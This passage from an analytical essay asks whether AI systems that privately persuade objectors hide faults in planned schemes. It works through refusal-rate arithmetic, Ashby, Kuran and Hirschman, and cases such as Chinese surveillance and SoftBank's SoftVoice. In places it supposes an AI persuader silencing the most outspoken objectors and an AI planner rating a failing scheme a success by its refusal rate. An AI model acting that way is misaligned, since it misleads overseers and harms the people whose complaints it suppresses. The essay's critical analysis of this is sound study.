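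One reader of Schneier's post replied that people could simply try the forbidden thing somewhere else. Another answered that they would have to be free to leave and would need a country willing to let them in. Evidence from other places is also more useful for some questions than for others. Marijuana affects people in much the same way on either side of a border, but a farmer can't tell from a harvest in the next district whether rice will rot on their own plot. And planners may ignore a foreign example, as most communist governments did after Poland and Yugoslavia largely abandoned collective farming.

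A stronger reply is that strict enforcement gets bad laws repealed sooner. In his 1869 inaugural address, reprinted by Salem Press, President Ulysses Grant said he knew of no method for getting such laws repealed as effective as their "stringent execution". Another of Schneier's readers applied this to speed limits, which Americans tolerate because they can usually ignore them. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer, quoted in *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, thinks legislators would soon revisit an irrational law if a senator's daughter were as likely to get caught as anyone else.

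Some evidence suggests that strict enforcement provokes opposition. *Speeding into the Future* reports that voters rejected red-light or speed cameras in 39 of 43 local referendums. Places that hold such a vote probably already have strong opposition, so the count may exaggerate how unpopular cameras are. Rejecting cameras is also different from raising the speed limit, and these voters may have wanted to keep a law that they could sometimes break.

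*Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a fictional speech from 2031 about a machine that reports almost every crime, casts doubt on whether enforcement would improve the law. In the story, the machine publishes offenders' names, and the stigma makes it hard for them to campaign for reform. Many of the rich and well-connected ask the authorities for mercy in their own cases instead of trying to change the law. The incentive to do this also exists outside fiction, and it creates the same problem as an exemption that nobody counts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2022), a legal blog, describes another obstacle to reform. A ban drives out the most law-abiding users and dealers, so voters picture the typical offender as a criminal and may support harsher punishment.

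Marlinspike and Grant may both be right, because they have different situations in mind. Marlinspike imagines a law that officials have enforced perfectly from the start, so that nobody knows what they are missing. Grant's remedy works best when enforcement suddenly becomes strict and interrupts an established habit, because people then know what they would lose, as drivers who have broken the speed limit for years do.

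A more serious difficulty is that crimes harm people. The story in *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* includes a proposal to let the machine detect only one crime in three, which would leave room for useful disobedience, and the speaker asks his audience to imagine explaining that lottery to the victims. Marlinspike's examples are acts that mainly affect people who agree to them. But murder is not a useful experiment for anyone, and parents who refused smallpox vaccination put children at risk.

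Lax enforcement is also unequal. Thomas notes that attitudes to recreational drugs changed most among college-educated white Americans, who could break the law with the least risk. Courts kept convicting young Black men disproportionately, although rates of drug use differ little by race. The case for leaving room to disobey is therefore strongest where the act harms few other people and officials are equally lenient with everyone. The farmer's choice of rice for her own plot could easily meet both conditions.

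### What persuasion adds

Perfect enforcement stops people from refusing but doesn't remove their wish to refuse. The drivers with interlocks were angry and knew why. If the ministry buys up the old seed, the farmer can still tell a journalist that she wants it back. But if an AI system has talked her into the new rice, she no longer wants the old seed. It is still in the shop and no law forbids it, so if a researcher asks whether anyone is preventing her from planting it, she will honestly answer no.

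Some proposals for automated law fall between these two cases. Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, imagine a government that constantly sends each person instructions for obeying the law. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, discusses an example in which one driver gets a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. He fears that people who follow such directives automatically will lose the ability to make moral judgments, including about the rules themselves. But the driver can at least recognize the instruction as one and resent it, whereas the persuaded farmer regards her reason for planting the rice as her own.

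Custers writes that people often don't challenge the way the design of a website or app steers them because they haven't noticed it. People who notice may still give way, as participants in the stock-ranking experiment did.

Persuasion has an advantage over threats. Thomas argues that a state should want its citizens to follow the law for the right reasons, and a farmer who plants because she thinks the rice is a good crop seems closer to that ideal than one who plants to avoid a fine. But her reason also has to be a good one. If she has been wrongly persuaded that the rice will survive a month of flooding, she understands her own field less accurately than if she had planted only to avoid the fine.

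Her new belief may not last, since most of AI's effect on opinions wore off in the contests with human persuaders. But the ministry only needs her to stay persuaded until she has sown the seed. Even if the October flood changes her mind again, persuasion will have hidden the fault for one season.

### The contented convert

Suppose the persuasion lasts, and the farmer sincerely approves of a scheme that is still faulty. She is not practising false compliance, because she has nothing to hide. Whether her approval counts in the scheme's favour depends on which standard of error the critic uses.

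It makes no difference to the planner's own aim, because the ministry wants more grain and her plot produces none. But the ministry has lost time. If she had refused in spring, it would have had a warning before she planted. Instead, it learns of the problem from the harvest figures, after she has lost the year's crop.

By the standard of harm, people judge for themselves whether a scheme harms them, but their judgment counts only if it is informed. If the system misled her about the flooding, her approval doesn't count. If she knows all the relevant facts and decides she can live with the loss, then by this standard the scheme no longer harms her, and an outsider who insists that it does is overruling her much as a planner would.

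A case in which the system has changed her values is harder to judge. It might tell her the truth about the water but gradually convince her that a good citizen plants what the ministry recommends. She would lose as much rice as before but no longer mind. Philosophers discuss a similar problem with adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they cannot have.

Not every changed desire is a product of manipulation. Marlinspike himself thinks that life's most meaningful experiences change what a person wants. Someone who came to accept gay couples after living next door to one had such an experience. But that person learned from the couple themselves, while the farmer heard arguments that a planner's system had chosen because they would persuade her. A fair test is whether she would still approve after hearing the best case against the rice and learning how the system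 had persuaded her. If she would, we have little reason left to say that the scheme harms her.

Whether the scheme is just depends less on how the tenant feels about it. Suppose the system has made her content to let her landlord keep all the extra harvest. Consent can sometimes remove an injustice, which is why volunteering differs from forced labour, but a volunteer can refuse before the work begins. The tenant had no say in the scheme, and the planner obtained her approval afterwards by influencing her opinion of it. The landlord still takes the extra rice, and a neighbour who rents from him but never spoke to the system still has the complaint that the tenant used to share.

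## How answering objections one by one can hide a shared fault

The farmer with the flooded plot is one of thousands, and a ministry that plans for a whole country would hardly have noticed her refusal anyway. The fourth premise matters because an AI system can also talk to all the other farmers. If hundreds of them have the same problem with the new rice and the system settles each case separately, the ministry may never learn that the rice is at fault.

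How much it can still learn is partly a matter of arithmetic. As before, suppose that 10% of households object to a sound variety and 30% to a faulty one, and that the ministry starts out thinking the two equally likely. An AI system now talks to every household that objects and wins some of them over without changing the rice. The ministry sees only the remaining refusal. Each household that still refuses has a likelihood ratio of

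(30% × share of objectors who hold out if the rice is faulty) ÷ (10% × share who hold out if it is sound).

| Objectors the system wins over | Remaining refusal if sound | Remaining refusal if faulty | Likelihood ratio of each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| 90% in either case | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| 70% if sound, 90% if faulty | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| As many as it takes to leave 2% refusing | 2% | 2% | 1 |
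| 95% if sound, 60% if faulty | 0.5% | 12% | 24 |

These rates are invented, and most are far higher than those AI achieved with parents in the vaccination trials. Weak persuasion barely affects the evidence. If the system won over only a fifth of objectors, 8% or 24% of households would still refuse, and the ministry would need to visit about 30% more households to learn as much as before.

### A diluted signal

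Suppose the system persuades 90% of objectors whether or not the rice is sound, and the ministry knows this. It will see 1% of households refusing if the rice is sound and 3% if it is faulty. Each refusal is still as informative, because it remains three times as likely if the rice is faulty. But an official who visits 20 households will now probably find no refusals, which should lower his estimate of the probability of a fault only from 50% to 40%. If he forgets about the persuasion and uses the old refusal rates, he will put it at under 1%.

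The ministry now needs about 240 households to learn as much as it once did from 20. When the rice is faulty, the average evidence from one household, measured by the expected logarithm of its likelihood ratio, falls from 0.154 to 0.013, or to about a twelfth. Seven refusals among 240 households would raise the probability of a fault to about 95%, almost as high as 6 among 20 did. Complete returns from a district of 1,000 households would leave the ministry with hardly any doubt, since it would see about 30 refusals if the rice were faulty, compared with 10 if it were sound.

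If households in a large population decide separately, even very effective persuasion leaves a usable warning. A small population is more of a problem. If the rice fails only along one river, where 20 households farm, the ministry has no other 220 to visit. If Hayek is right, a central office is also least likely to learn of such local faults in any other way.

Clerical errors also matter more after the persuasion. Suppose clerks wrongly record 2% of complying households as refusing. These errors made little difference when 30% of households really refused. After the persuasion, real refusals are about as rare as the errors, and the ministry needs about 24 times as many households as it did before with the same error rate.

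### An unknown success rate

If a ministry does not know how persuasive its system is, counting more households will not help it tell whether the rice is faulty. Suppose 3% of households refuse. The rice may be faulty, with 30% of households having objected and the system having won over 90% of them. Or the rice may be sound, with only 10% having objected and the system having won over 70% of them. A census of a million households would measure the 3% more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct.

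With luck, the ministry could still tell whether the rice was faulty. If it thought success rates of 70% and 90% equally likely, a remaining refusal rate of 9% could only mean that the rice was faulty, and 1% could only mean that it was sound. But half the time the rate would be 3%, and the ministry would learn nothing about whether the rice was faulty.

The ministry can't safely assume that its system will succeed at the same rate as someone else's campaign, since even the two trials of chatbots for the HPV vaccine had very different results. It would do better to keep the system away from some randomly chosen households and count how many refuse. The ministry would learn as much from twenty such households as it did from the official's original visit, and a hundred would nearly settle the question. But someone has to decide in advance to leave those households alone, and an office that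 wants high compliance has a reason not to.

### Holding refusal at a fixed level

Officials often work to targets. If the ministry tells the system to keep talking to people until only 2% of households refuse, and the system succeeds, 2% will refuse whether the rice grows well or fails. The refusal rate is then no evidence of whether the scheme works.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) why success of this kind hides information. A regulator is anything that keeps an important quantity steady despite outside disturbances. The better it works, the less that quantity reveals about the disturbances. In a room with a good air conditioner and the blinds drawn, for example, nobody can tell what the weather is like. A system that holds refusal at 2% works the same way, so the refusal rate doesn't reveal the faults of the rice.

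But an air conditioner uses more electricity on a hot day, so anyone who sees the bill can make a fair guess about the weather. Similarly, the persuasion system has to change more minds when the rice is faulty. In a district of 1,000 households, reducing the number of objectors to 20 means persuading 80 people if the rice is sound and 100 objected at first, but 280 if it is faulty and 300 objected. A ministry that knows how many people were persuaded can add the 20 who still refuse to recover the original number of objectors. It can therefore find the warning in the record of persuasion, even though the refusal rate no longer shows it. Whether anyone with the power to change the scheme would read that record is a separate problem.

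Some persuaders leave no useful record of effort. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell stops every kind of blow, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch his opponent closely. A fencer who parries well loses no blood, but he has seen every thrust. An AI system that answers the farmer's point about flooding resembles the fencer, because it has to receive the objection before it can reply. A system that sends every household the same long list of arguments is more like the shell. It sends 1,000 lists whether the rice is sound or faulty, so its effort doesn't show which it is. Such a system is a realistic possibility, because personal data added little to AI's persuasiveness in the political experiments.

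Ashby also has a theorem that helps explain why personalized influence might hide more than a uniform lesson does. Suppose a regulator has three possible responses to nine possible disturbances, and any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below three (nine divided by three). With only one response, it cannot reduce them at all. A planner who gives everyone the same lesson has only one response, while a system with hundreds of possible replies could in principle bring hundreds of different objectors to the same result. Real objections fit the theorem only loosely, because one argument can deal with several of them. For example, a warning that the bank will notice might silence both a farmer with a flooded plot and a farmer with no straw.

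Whether a shared fault is visible also depends on when objections are answered. A thermostat acts only after the water has begun to cool, and Ashby shows that no regulator of this type can be perfect. It uses small errors to prevent large ones, so the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it gets about the disturbances it has to correct. Similarly, a persuasion system that responds only after households refuse cannot prevent those first refusals, and a ministry that counts refusals from the first day will see them. A system that predicts objections and answers them before the seed arrives could prevent every refusal, much as Ashby's mouse runs for its hole when the cat approaches. The fault would be hardest to see if AI could predict each farmer's objection, but the evidence that it can do this is thin.

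The ministry is also a regulator, and it could use the small error shown by a few hundred refusals in spring to prevent a large one in October, but only if the system leaves those refusals visible.

The planner may be an AI system that designs the scheme and also answers the objections, so no report has to pass between offices. But if its designers told it to judge the scheme by the refusal rate, it could hold 280 conversations about flooding and still rate the scheme a success.

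### Objections that survive a good argument

Persuasion could also make refusal a better warning. If the rice is sound, the system can give good answers, and most objectors may accept them. If the rice rots in standing water, a farmer can see this in her own plot and reject what the system tells her. Suppose the system persuades 95% of objectors when the rice is sound but only 60% when it is faulty. The remaining refusal rate is then 0.5% for sound rice and 12% for faulty rice, so a refusal is 24 times as likely if the variety is faulty.

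An official who finds 2 refusals among 20 households should now put the probability of a fault at about 98%. Before the persuasion, the same 2 refusals would have reassured him, because the probability would have been 9%. The system has in effect filtered out the mistaken objections. If the rice is faulty, the ministry needs to sample only a little over half as many households as it did before the persuasion.

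Persuasion ought to work this way, and people who trust open argument tend to assume it does. The experiments only partly support that assumption, since true claims had little advantage until participants learned which answers were right. The filter may therefore fail for faults people can't see for themselves.

Persuasion may remove more of the objections that point to a real fault than of those that don't. Some households refuse a sound variety because they are free-riding on their neighbours' crops. They already know that the rice is good, so hearing about its merits gives them no reason to change. Households that refuse a faulty variety are more likely to be worried about it, and reassurance might work on them. Suppose that, before any persuasion, 10% of households would refuse a sound variety and 30% would refuse a faulty one. If the system won over 70% of the first group and 90% of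 the second, 3% would refuse in either case, and a ministry that knew both success rates exactly still couldn't tell from the refusals whether the variety was sound. If the system won over 95% of the second group, only 1.5% would refuse the faulty rice, compared with 3% for the sound rice, so each refusal would be evidence that the rice was sound.

How well resistance warns of a faulty scheme depends on which objectors keep refusing. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly report an average shift in opinion, which doesn't show who those objectors are. A more useful experiment would give some people a well-founded objection to a scheme and others a mistaken one, then compare how many in each group still refused after talking with the AI.

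### Knowing about a fault without having to fix it

In all these calculations, the ministry wants to know whether the rice is faulty. Suppose instead that it reconsiders a scheme only when more than 20% of households refuse, because it can then no longer meet its planting target. Without persuasion, this rule works well: 10% of households refuse a sound variety and 30% refuse a faulty one, so the ministry reconsiders only the faulty one.

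With persuasion, the faulty variety also goes ahead. If the system wins over 90% of objectors, refusal is 3%. Even if people with well-founded objections tend to be harder to persuade and 12% of households refuse, refusal is still below the ministry's limit. The ministry's statisticians can be almost certain that the rice is faulty, but the ministry has no pressing reason to listen to them.

The system doesn't have to be very persuasive to have this effect. It can bring refusal down from 30% to the limit of 20% by winning over only one objector in three. At that success rate the evidence is still strong, since the ministry would need only about 50% more households to learn as much as before. Households therefore lose their leverage well before the ministry loses the information their refusals provide. If planners act only when refusal hurts them, moderately persuasive AI could be enough to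 keep a bad scheme going.

The ministry could lower its limit from 20% to 2%, which would separate 1% from 3%. That works if the 20% was just a rule in a manual, but not if it was based on how many refusals would make the ministry miss its target, because refusal by 3% of households wouldn't do that, however alarming it is. Vietnam's leaders had figures that counted against collective farming long before grain shortages made them change it.

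Before AI, a ministry that had to send officials to argue with 280 households would have noticed the cost of their travel and wages, and might have wondered whether different seed would be cheaper. If AI makes each conversation nearly free, the ministry also loses this reason to reconsider the seed.

### What objectors don't learn about each other

In the arithmetic so far, each household counts as a separate source of evidence. But households also affect one another, and many people will complain only if they think others agree with them.

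The economist Timur Kuran, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), explained why some revolutions surprise everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the end of Iran's monarchy, a CIA study found the country stable and the Shah secure. The following spring, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately expected the Shah to survive. Kuran argues that people who dislike a strong government pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. By doing so, they mislead the government and keep "even each other in the dark".

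In Kuran's model, each person weighs both the reward for publicly taking a side, which grows with the number of people already on it, and the discomfort of misrepresenting what they really think. Whether someone speaks out therefore depends on how many others they expect to join them. In one of his worked cases, everyone keeps supporting the government as long as people expect the opposition to have less than 20% support. If they come to expect more than that, one group after another changes sides until nobody supports the government.

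In a simpler case, whether anyone complains depends on one household. Ten households in a hamlet dislike the new rice. The first will complain at the village meeting whatever the others do. The second will complain if one household already has, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, which will complain only after the other nine have. All ten end up complaining. If the AI system privately satisfies the first household, nobody complains, even though the other nine dislike the rice as much as before.

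When people wait for each other like this, a system can silence a meeting without being very persuasive. It can also influence what people expect others to do. In the imagined Kedah case, the system told a nervous farmer that others in the village had begun to pay. Even if this was true, it might keep him from finding out that most of them had wanted to refuse.

According to Kuran, a typical person knows their own view and perhaps those of relatives and close friends, but these are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. A poll would tell them more, but it costs money and most of the benefit goes to other people. Villagers can find this out more easily than most people. The tithe evaders of Sedaka knew each other's methods, and private chats with an official system would not have stopped them from talking at the market. People who use the same benefits website in different cities may never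 meet. Separate conversations are therefore most likely to hide a shared fault when the people it harms are already strangers to each other.

This kind of silence can also break suddenly. The nine households still object, and one bad harvest could lead somebody to speak first. People who were sincerely and lastingly persuaded would not add to this danger, but AI's effect on opinions tends to wear off. A ministry might therefore have a district full of people who had quietly gone back to their old view, each believing that the neighbours were content. Kuran argues that governments in this position look unshakeable until shortly before they fall.

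Kuran's theory is hard to test in advance because it is about views that people hide. Some of his evidence that Iranians secretly resented the Shah comes from accounts they gave after the revolution. He acknowledges that people then had good reason to exaggerate how early they had turned against the old order. The part of the theory that matters here is the more modest and believable claim that people have less reason to voice a complaint when they don't know that others share it.

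The theory also suggests why a nervous planner might prefer private settlements. Kuran quotes the historian Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform, and explains that greater freedom to criticize lets people discover how many others are discontented. If the ministry publicly exempts riverside farmers from planting the new rice, every farmer with wet land learns that the problem is common, which they would not learn if the ministry settled with each of them privately.

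### Satisfying the loudest first

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization that is getting worse. Exit means leaving it, and voice means complaining in the hope of changing it. Hirschman noticed that exit can reduce the pressure on a poor performer to improve, although economists usually expect it to increase that pressure. When Nigeria's railway served its customers badly, those who minded most switched to trucks. The railway lost the people who would have pressed hardest for improvement, and because it could rely on public money, losing their business did it little harm.

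Hirschman concluded from this that those who run what he called a lazy monopoly may gain by creating "some limited opportunities for exit" for people whose complaints would be uncomfortable. Washington Monthly quotes the passage.

An AI system could target such opportunities very precisely. Suppose 300 of the district's 1,000 households object to the rice, and 15 of those would have written to a newspaper or gone to see their representative. If the ministry tells the system to reduce trouble, the system might start with those 15 and offer each an exemption, a payment or a long and patient conversation. If all 15 then stop refusing, refusal falls only from 30% to 28.5%. That rate would still be strong evidence of a fault, but the people most willing to explain the fault would have stopped talking about it.

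This would not always work. Outspoken people may be the hardest to win over, and a farmer who gets better seed after writing to the newspaper may tell its readers how she got it. The loudest complaint is also not always the best evidence, since landowners facing a land reform complain loudly too. Favouring the loudest people would do a different kind of damage, by protecting those with influence from the scheme's harms while everyone else still suffered them. The ministry would do better to begin with the objections it could not answer, whoever made them.

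### Sorting people by what persuades them

People recognize a shared complaint more easily when they can see what they have in common. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade discuss how algorithms affect this in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023). Their term "high-tech modernism," adapted from Scott's "high modernism," means using machine learning to organize social, economic and political life, a task that high modernists gave to officials with paper files.

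Farrell and Fourcade argue that older classifications, however crude, allowed a kind of feedback. People who knew which category an office had put them in could accept it, dispute it or refuse to behave as it required, and officials sometimes changed the category in response. People can do this deliberately only if they know the category exists. Algorithms often sort people without their knowledge, track how they react and sort them again. The system still gets feedback, and may get more than before, but people don't know they are supplying it.

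Their main example is credit in the United States. Lenders used to practise redlining, marking poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks. Anyone who looked at a map could see the discrimination, and residents of a marked neighbourhood knew that their neighbours were in the same position. After laws forbade lenders to use such categories, they turned to scores for individuals. Later systems drew on weaker clues, such as how charged a borrower usually keeps their phone. These scores can still produce racial disparities, but a person with a low score has no obvious group to join. Farrell and Fourcade conclude that categories fitted to individuals make it harder for people to see that they share a common fate.

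Personalized influence could also separate people because a persuader sorts them by what will change their minds. Suppose three farmers have plots that flood every October. An AI system tells one that planting the new rice is a civic duty, shows another the price it will fetch, and tells the third how many neighbours have planted it. All three plant it. If they later compare notes, they will talk about duty, prices and neighbours, and may not discover that they all began by worrying about water, even though a map of the river would have grouped them together.

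The history of redlining also limits what this argument can show. Lenders openly and routinely used race and sex to judge borrowers until the 1970s. Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that under the worst high-modernist schemes, the public noticed the failures but planners ignored its views. Visible categories helped people organize, but those in power could still ignore them. Digital records can also reveal patterns that no individual could see, if researchers or regulators can examine them. The essay interprets broad changes and doesn't measure how often people have failed to notice a shared problem because an algorithm treated them separately.

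### A unanimous vote

Suppose the village meets after the conversations, and all 20 households vote for the new rice. Elizabeth Anderson's work on democracy gives a reason to be suspicious of that vote, even though it looks like the best possible endorsement.

Anderson argues that a consensus implies that the group has met every objection or found something that outweighs it. A group that aims at consensus therefore presses its last dissenters to give way, and once they have, it has no reason to return to what worried them. A majority vote represents disagreement more honestly. If the village had voted before the system spoke to anyone, the result might have been 14 to 6. The minutes would have shown that six households still objected, and people would have known whom to ask if the crop later failed.

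Separate conversations can hide more than an ordinary push for consensus does, because a farmer who raises the flooding only with the system and then gives way has told nobody in the village. If the farmer had raised it at a meeting before giving way, 19 other households would at least have heard about it, and one of them might have remembered it in October.

Consensus can also protect objectors. If a group really requires everyone's agreement, a single household can block the rice until the ministry supplies a variety that survives flooding. This rule gives each person far more leverage than a majority vote would. Anderson's worry applies when the group persuades the household to drop its objection without changing the rice. The vote is 20 to 0 in both cases, so the planner has to check whether the scheme changed before the objections stopped.

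### When the premise holds

Whether the fault stays hidden depends on several conditions:

| The fault tends to stay hidden when | The fault tends to show when |
|---|---|
| The planner sees only how many people refuse after the persuasion | The planner also sees how many objected at first, or leaves some people unpersuaded for comparison |
| The planner doesn't know what share of objectors the system wins over | The planner has measured that share for this scheme |
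| The system works towards a fixed level of compliance and nobody examines its effort | Someone counts how many people it had to persuade, and what they objected to |
| Well-founded objections give way as easily as mistaken ones | Well-founded objections survive more often |
| The fault affects a small group that nobody counts separately | It affects many people, or officials compare places |
| Objectors don't meet, or those who would speak first have been satisfied | Objectors can compare their reasons and see how many agree |

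The premise's claim that the fault remains unseen is too strong, because one condition from the right-hand column can be enough to expose it. The claim that the fault stays in place is harder to reject. When planners act only under pressure, a system that persuades a third of the objectors can keep a scheme going even though its faults are easy to see.

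## Cases observed so far in states, services and chatbots

A direct test of the fourth premise would need many districts under the same faulty scheme. An AI system would talk to the objectors in half of them, and researchers would record how long each planner took to repair the scheme. No published study appears to have run this test or otherwise measured whether personalized AI influence made a planner less likely to correct a scheme. The nearest cases each lack a large part of the process. For example, Chinese police have used AI to reduce protest without persuading anybody, and American companies have ended complaints one at a time without using AI.

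### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of local unrest in China with local police contracts to buy facial-recognition systems. According to TerraDaily, the researchers found 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports.

Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This made it hard to tell whether the technology worked, because the places with the most of it also had the most unrest.

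Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather. Rain, thunder and similar conditions affect whether people protest, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather would normally bring to a prefecture, and found that it brought less where police already had a lot of AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run places that buy modern software and have fewer protests. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

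Facial recognition deters people or helps police catch them, so those who stayed at home may have been as angry as before. The study counts protests but not evasion, which may have continued or even grown. Most importantly, it doesn't track what happened to the grievances. Beraja and colleagues mention that extreme weather can cause hardship that officials then handle badly, so some of the protests that didn't happen might have been about a real failure of government. Nobody has checked whether such failures lasted longer where the police had more AI.

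One of their smaller findings is that police forces that bought the technology hired fewer new officers a year later and put a larger share of the recruits in desk jobs. A government that needs fewer officers on the street depends less on the cooperation of officers who might sympathize with the crowd.

### Surveillance and public goods

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, comes closer to measuring how a government treats people once it has less to fear from them. Xu argues that a dictator who punishes critics can't easily find out who they are, a problem Kuran's work on hidden opposition also describes. Because he can't identify the few people likely to organize a revolt, he spends money on things that benefit everyone, such as welfare and schools, so that moderates have little reason to join one. If surveillance lets him identify the organizers, he can arrest them, which costs less.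 Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would bring more arrests and less spending on the public.

Xu could test this because China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system, reached different places at different times. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 prefectures had finished it by 2005, and some 280 finished later. County governments in the early prefectures then spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security, depending on the statistical method. A later phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and urban districts. Political arrests there rose by about 0.1 per county each year, nearly doubling the average.

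Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance, as did the number of hospital beds, though Xu doesn't claim that any service shrank. The slower growth fits the idea that people lose leverage when a government can deal with troublemakers individually. A simpler explanation for part of it could be that surveillance is expensive, and a county that pays for it has less to spend on hospitals.

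A local official in Sichuan also told Xu how the system kept petitioners from reaching higher authorities. Chinese citizens can petition these authorities about the conduct of lower ones. When a petitioner on the police's list booked a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. This is one official's account, and it doesn't show how many of the petitioners had found a real fault.

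Xu's data end in 2017, and the early system relied on databases and keyword searches that are primitive by today's standards. By then the numbers of political prisoners in pilot and other counties had converged. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the system, and the data are consistent with both. If people had learned to hide, everyday resistance had adapted to surveillance within a few years.

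### Censorship software that runs short of examples

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang found that the more repression there had been, the less accurate censorship software was, and that it did worst during political crises. He tested this on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, scoring them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content, according to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. People who expect punishment don't write what they think, so the software has few examples of real dissent to learn from. Training it on more posts by the same cautious people hardly helped.

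Training it on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, did help. Law (2026), an exiled Hong Kong activist, is less impressed by this remedy in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, because people in China use puns and code words that seldom appear on foreign sites, and human censors still decide the doubtful cases. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in a separate study that shares the title *AI-tocracy* with the one on facial recognition, also found a notable gap between what automated and human censors removed. They think the software is most useful for profiling users and sorting information. A censor also has to decide how suspicious a post must be before the software removes it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a low threshold angers innocent people and a high one misses real threats, so rulers swing between the two.

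Law's best example of what software can miss is the blank sheets of paper that people in several Chinese cities held up in November 2022 to protest against the country's severe COVID-19 restrictions. The government dropped most of the restrictions within about two weeks. The protests may have hastened the decision, but it is hard to say by how much, because infections were already spreading faster than the controls could contain them and local governments were struggling to pay for the controls.

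Yang's result is a problem for rulers who want to silence people and still know what they think. It is less of a problem for the planner in the argument about AI, whose system asks people for their objections before answering them. A farmer who trusts the system will tell it about the flooding. But if people learned to tell an official chatbot whatever ended the conversation fastest, honest data would become scarce again, and both the persuasion and the record of it would be of little use.

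### Softer voices in call centres

In February 2026 the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank launched SoftVoice, software that makes angry callers sound less angry to call-centre staff. If a customer shouts that her internet connection has failed for the third time, the operator hears the same words in a calmer tone. The software adjusts features such as pitch and intensity as the customer speaks. In tests, it reduced a measure of perceived anger by more than 30%, according to SoftBank (2026).

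The company has a good reason for this, because abuse of service workers is a serious problem in Japan. When SoftBank launched the software, a law requiring employers to protect staff from such abuse was due to take effect that October. An operator who isn't being shouted at may also listen better. But operators can hear in a customer's tone how much a fault matters and how close the customer is to leaving, which may not be clear from the words alone. Tech Newsday's *SoftBank plans to cancel out angry customer voices using AI* reported that the developers intended to leave a trace of anger in the voice for this reason.

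SoftVoice also plays automated warnings to callers who are abusive or stay on the line too long. A SoftBank official quoted in Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) said that it is often hard to tell harassment from a legitimate complaint. That is a sensible reason not to change the customer's words, but whoever sets up the warnings still has to decide what counts as harassment.

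The software acts on the employee, who usually has no power to repair the network. It doesn't try to change the customer's mind, and she can complain for as long as the company will listen. SoftBank says the software did not harm call quality or change how long staff took to handle calls. To find out whether it weakens complaints as a warning, someone would have to compare how many complaints operators passed on with and without it, and check whether managers fixed fewer faults when it was in use.

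### Private settlements and dangerous products

American lawsuits over defective products offer much more evidence about what happens when an organization settles with people separately. Suppose a car's roof collapses in an accident and the injured driver sues. The manufacturer has to give its internal tests to the driver's lawyers, but a judge may let the two sides keep the tests secret. If the company then settles with the driver before trial, other owners of the same car may never learn what the tests found.

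Reuters (2019) examined the 115 largest groups of product cases that federal courts combined over twenty years. In 55 of them, judges let the parties seal information relevant to public health or safety. Judges are generally supposed to weigh secrecy against the public interest, but they gave no explanation in 85% of the cases where they allowed secrecy, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *court secrecy in drug product liability cases* (2019). Nearly all such cases end before trial (Reuters, *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids*, 2019), so the evidence often stays secret indefinitely.

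In just a handful of cases where judges allowed secrecy, Reuters counts hundreds of thousands of people whom allegedly defective products later killed or seriously injured. Some of them would have been hurt even with a public warning, since warnings don't reach everybody and many people ignore them. The figure therefore shows only how many people a warning might have helped.

Victims' lawyers often accept the secrecy because a company may pay their client more or settle sooner in return, while the benefit of disclosure goes to strangers. Reuters' *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep Its Secrets* (2019) describes a woman named Lawlor, who was appalled that lawyers who had seen evidence about the strength of General Motors' roofs had not raised the alarm. She campaigned for years to expose the evidence. Tougher federal standards for vehicle roofs took full effect in 2016, though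 regulators had reasons besides her campaign to consider them.

Other research suggests that courts hide less than this. In *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues (2004) found sealed settlements in only 1,270 of the 288,846 cases they searched, or fewer than one in 200. In 97% of those 1,270 cases, anyone could read the complaint. Reagan adds in *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements* that the sealed part was typically just the settlement amount. But most confidential settlements are private contracts never filed in court, so this search could not find them. A public complaint is also weaker evidence than the manufacturer's own tests, because anyone can allege that a roof is weak.

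Some lawyers think secrecy needs no special justification. Grossman (2008), in *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation*, argues that a "secret settlement" is just a contract the parties haven't published, like nearly all contracts. Even Levine (2019), a Reuters journalist who criticized court secrecy before Congress, accepted that medical records and genuine trade secrets deserve protection. The dispute is mostly about evidence of danger, and other sources of warning are poor. Regulators collect complaints, but Reuters describes their databases as vast and full of mistakes, and many consumers don't know they can complain.

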